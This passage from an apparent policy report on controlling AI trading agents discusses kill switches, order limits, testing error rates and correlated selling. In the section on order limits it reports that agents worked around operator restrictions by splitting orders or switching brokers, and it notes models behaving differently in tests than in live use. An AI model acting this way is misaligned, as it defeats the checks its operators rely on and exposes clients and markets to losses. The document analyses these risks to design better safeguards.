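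A market-wide kill switch could itself cause losses, and it would be hard to know when to use it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members asked whether kill switches could unintentionally disrupt critical functions. Suppose an agent has bought $50 million of shares for a client and is selling $50 million of futures to offset the risk. If someone stops it after it has sold $30 million of futures, the client is left with $20 million of unprotected shares, and a 3% fall costs $600,000. If the switch stops many such agents at once, it also removes buyers from the market. Somebody would have to decide within minutes whether faulty models or bad news had caused the fall, which experienced staff at trading firms could not tell on 6 May 2010.

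Some think regulators are too slow to respond to AI. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach, but Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) rejected that criticism.

The objections are convincing against detailed rules on how agents should work, but less so against recording which orders come from agents. A reporting system for this would take years to build. The SEC adopted the rule that led to the US database of orders in 2012, and brokers did not start reporting to it until 2020.

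### Which existing controls would work on an agent

A limit on order size works regardless of why an agent placed the order. A hard block at $1 million rejects a $2 million order whether it came from a typing error, a false news report or a strategy the agent invented. Position and loss limits have the same advantage, because a firm can calculate an agent's positions and losses without understanding how it makes decisions.

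However, an agent may react to a limit in ways a conventional program would not. If a broker rejects its order to sell $5 million of shares, it may split the order into ten or try a second broker. It may intend no harm and be treating the rejection as an obstacle to its task. During 2026, AI agents repeatedly worked around restrictions their operators had set, so trading limits should sit outside the agent, in software it can't change. The limits also have to cover the total across all accounts the agent can use, the kind of check Knight lacked.

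Kill switches for a single firm should also work for AI agents, but the broker has to withdraw the agent's access as well as cancel its waiting orders, because cancelling them does not stop it from sending new ones. Speed is less of a problem than with high-frequency programs, since an agent that takes a few seconds to generate each order can do less before someone stops it. This advantage disappears if the agent has written a fast program that trades for it.

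Record-keeping is harder to adapt to AI agents. An investigator can see why a conventional algorithm traded by rerunning its code on the same data. To rerun an agent, the firm would have to keep the exact version of the model, the prompt, the documents the agent had read and its memory at the time. Even then, a second run may produce a different order.

Naming a responsible person gives a firm a reason to take care, as Hall's warning to heads of trading implies. But the EU rule assumes that this person approves a particular algorithm. If the firm rents a language model, the supplier may update it after approval, leaving the person responsible for a different model from the one they approved. When a private investor lets an agent trade through an ordinary account, the investor may be the only responsible person.

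Testing carries over least well. A fixed program that passes a test will pass again with the same inputs, and the firm has to repeat the test only when it changes the code. An agent may fail the second time, so a firm can only estimate its error rate. If an agent makes no serious error in n independent trials, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is about:

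highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ n

An agent that makes no serious errors in 1,000 trials could still have a true error rate of 0.3%, which would mean six serious errors a day at 2,000 orders a day. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble live trading. They may not, because the news changes, other traders adapt, and, as Breeden noted, some models behave differently in tests than in real use. EU rules already require firms to test again after a substantial change, but it is unclear whether a new sentence in the prompt or a month of accumulated memory would count as one. Firms could avoid some of these problems by keeping the same model version and erasing the agent's memory each day, but this would make the agent less capable.

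Better testing and stricter limits at each firm would still miss errors that firms share. Suppose 200 firms each let their agents sell up to $20 million in any ten minutes, and a false report leads all the agents to sell at once. Together they could sell $4 billion in that time without any firm breaking its limit. That is about as much as the mutual fund company set out to sell in the Flash Crash, and they would sell it twice as fast as the company's algorithm did. Each firm might also have tested its agents and found that selling was a sensible response to such a report.

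A market-wide limit, such as the cap on agents' total trading in Kohli's simulation, could fill this gap. An exchange could enforce such a cap only if it knew which orders came from agents. EU order records identify the algorithm by a code that each firm chooses, so a regulator could see that 200 firms had sold in the same ten minutes, but not that their agents all ran on the same language model.
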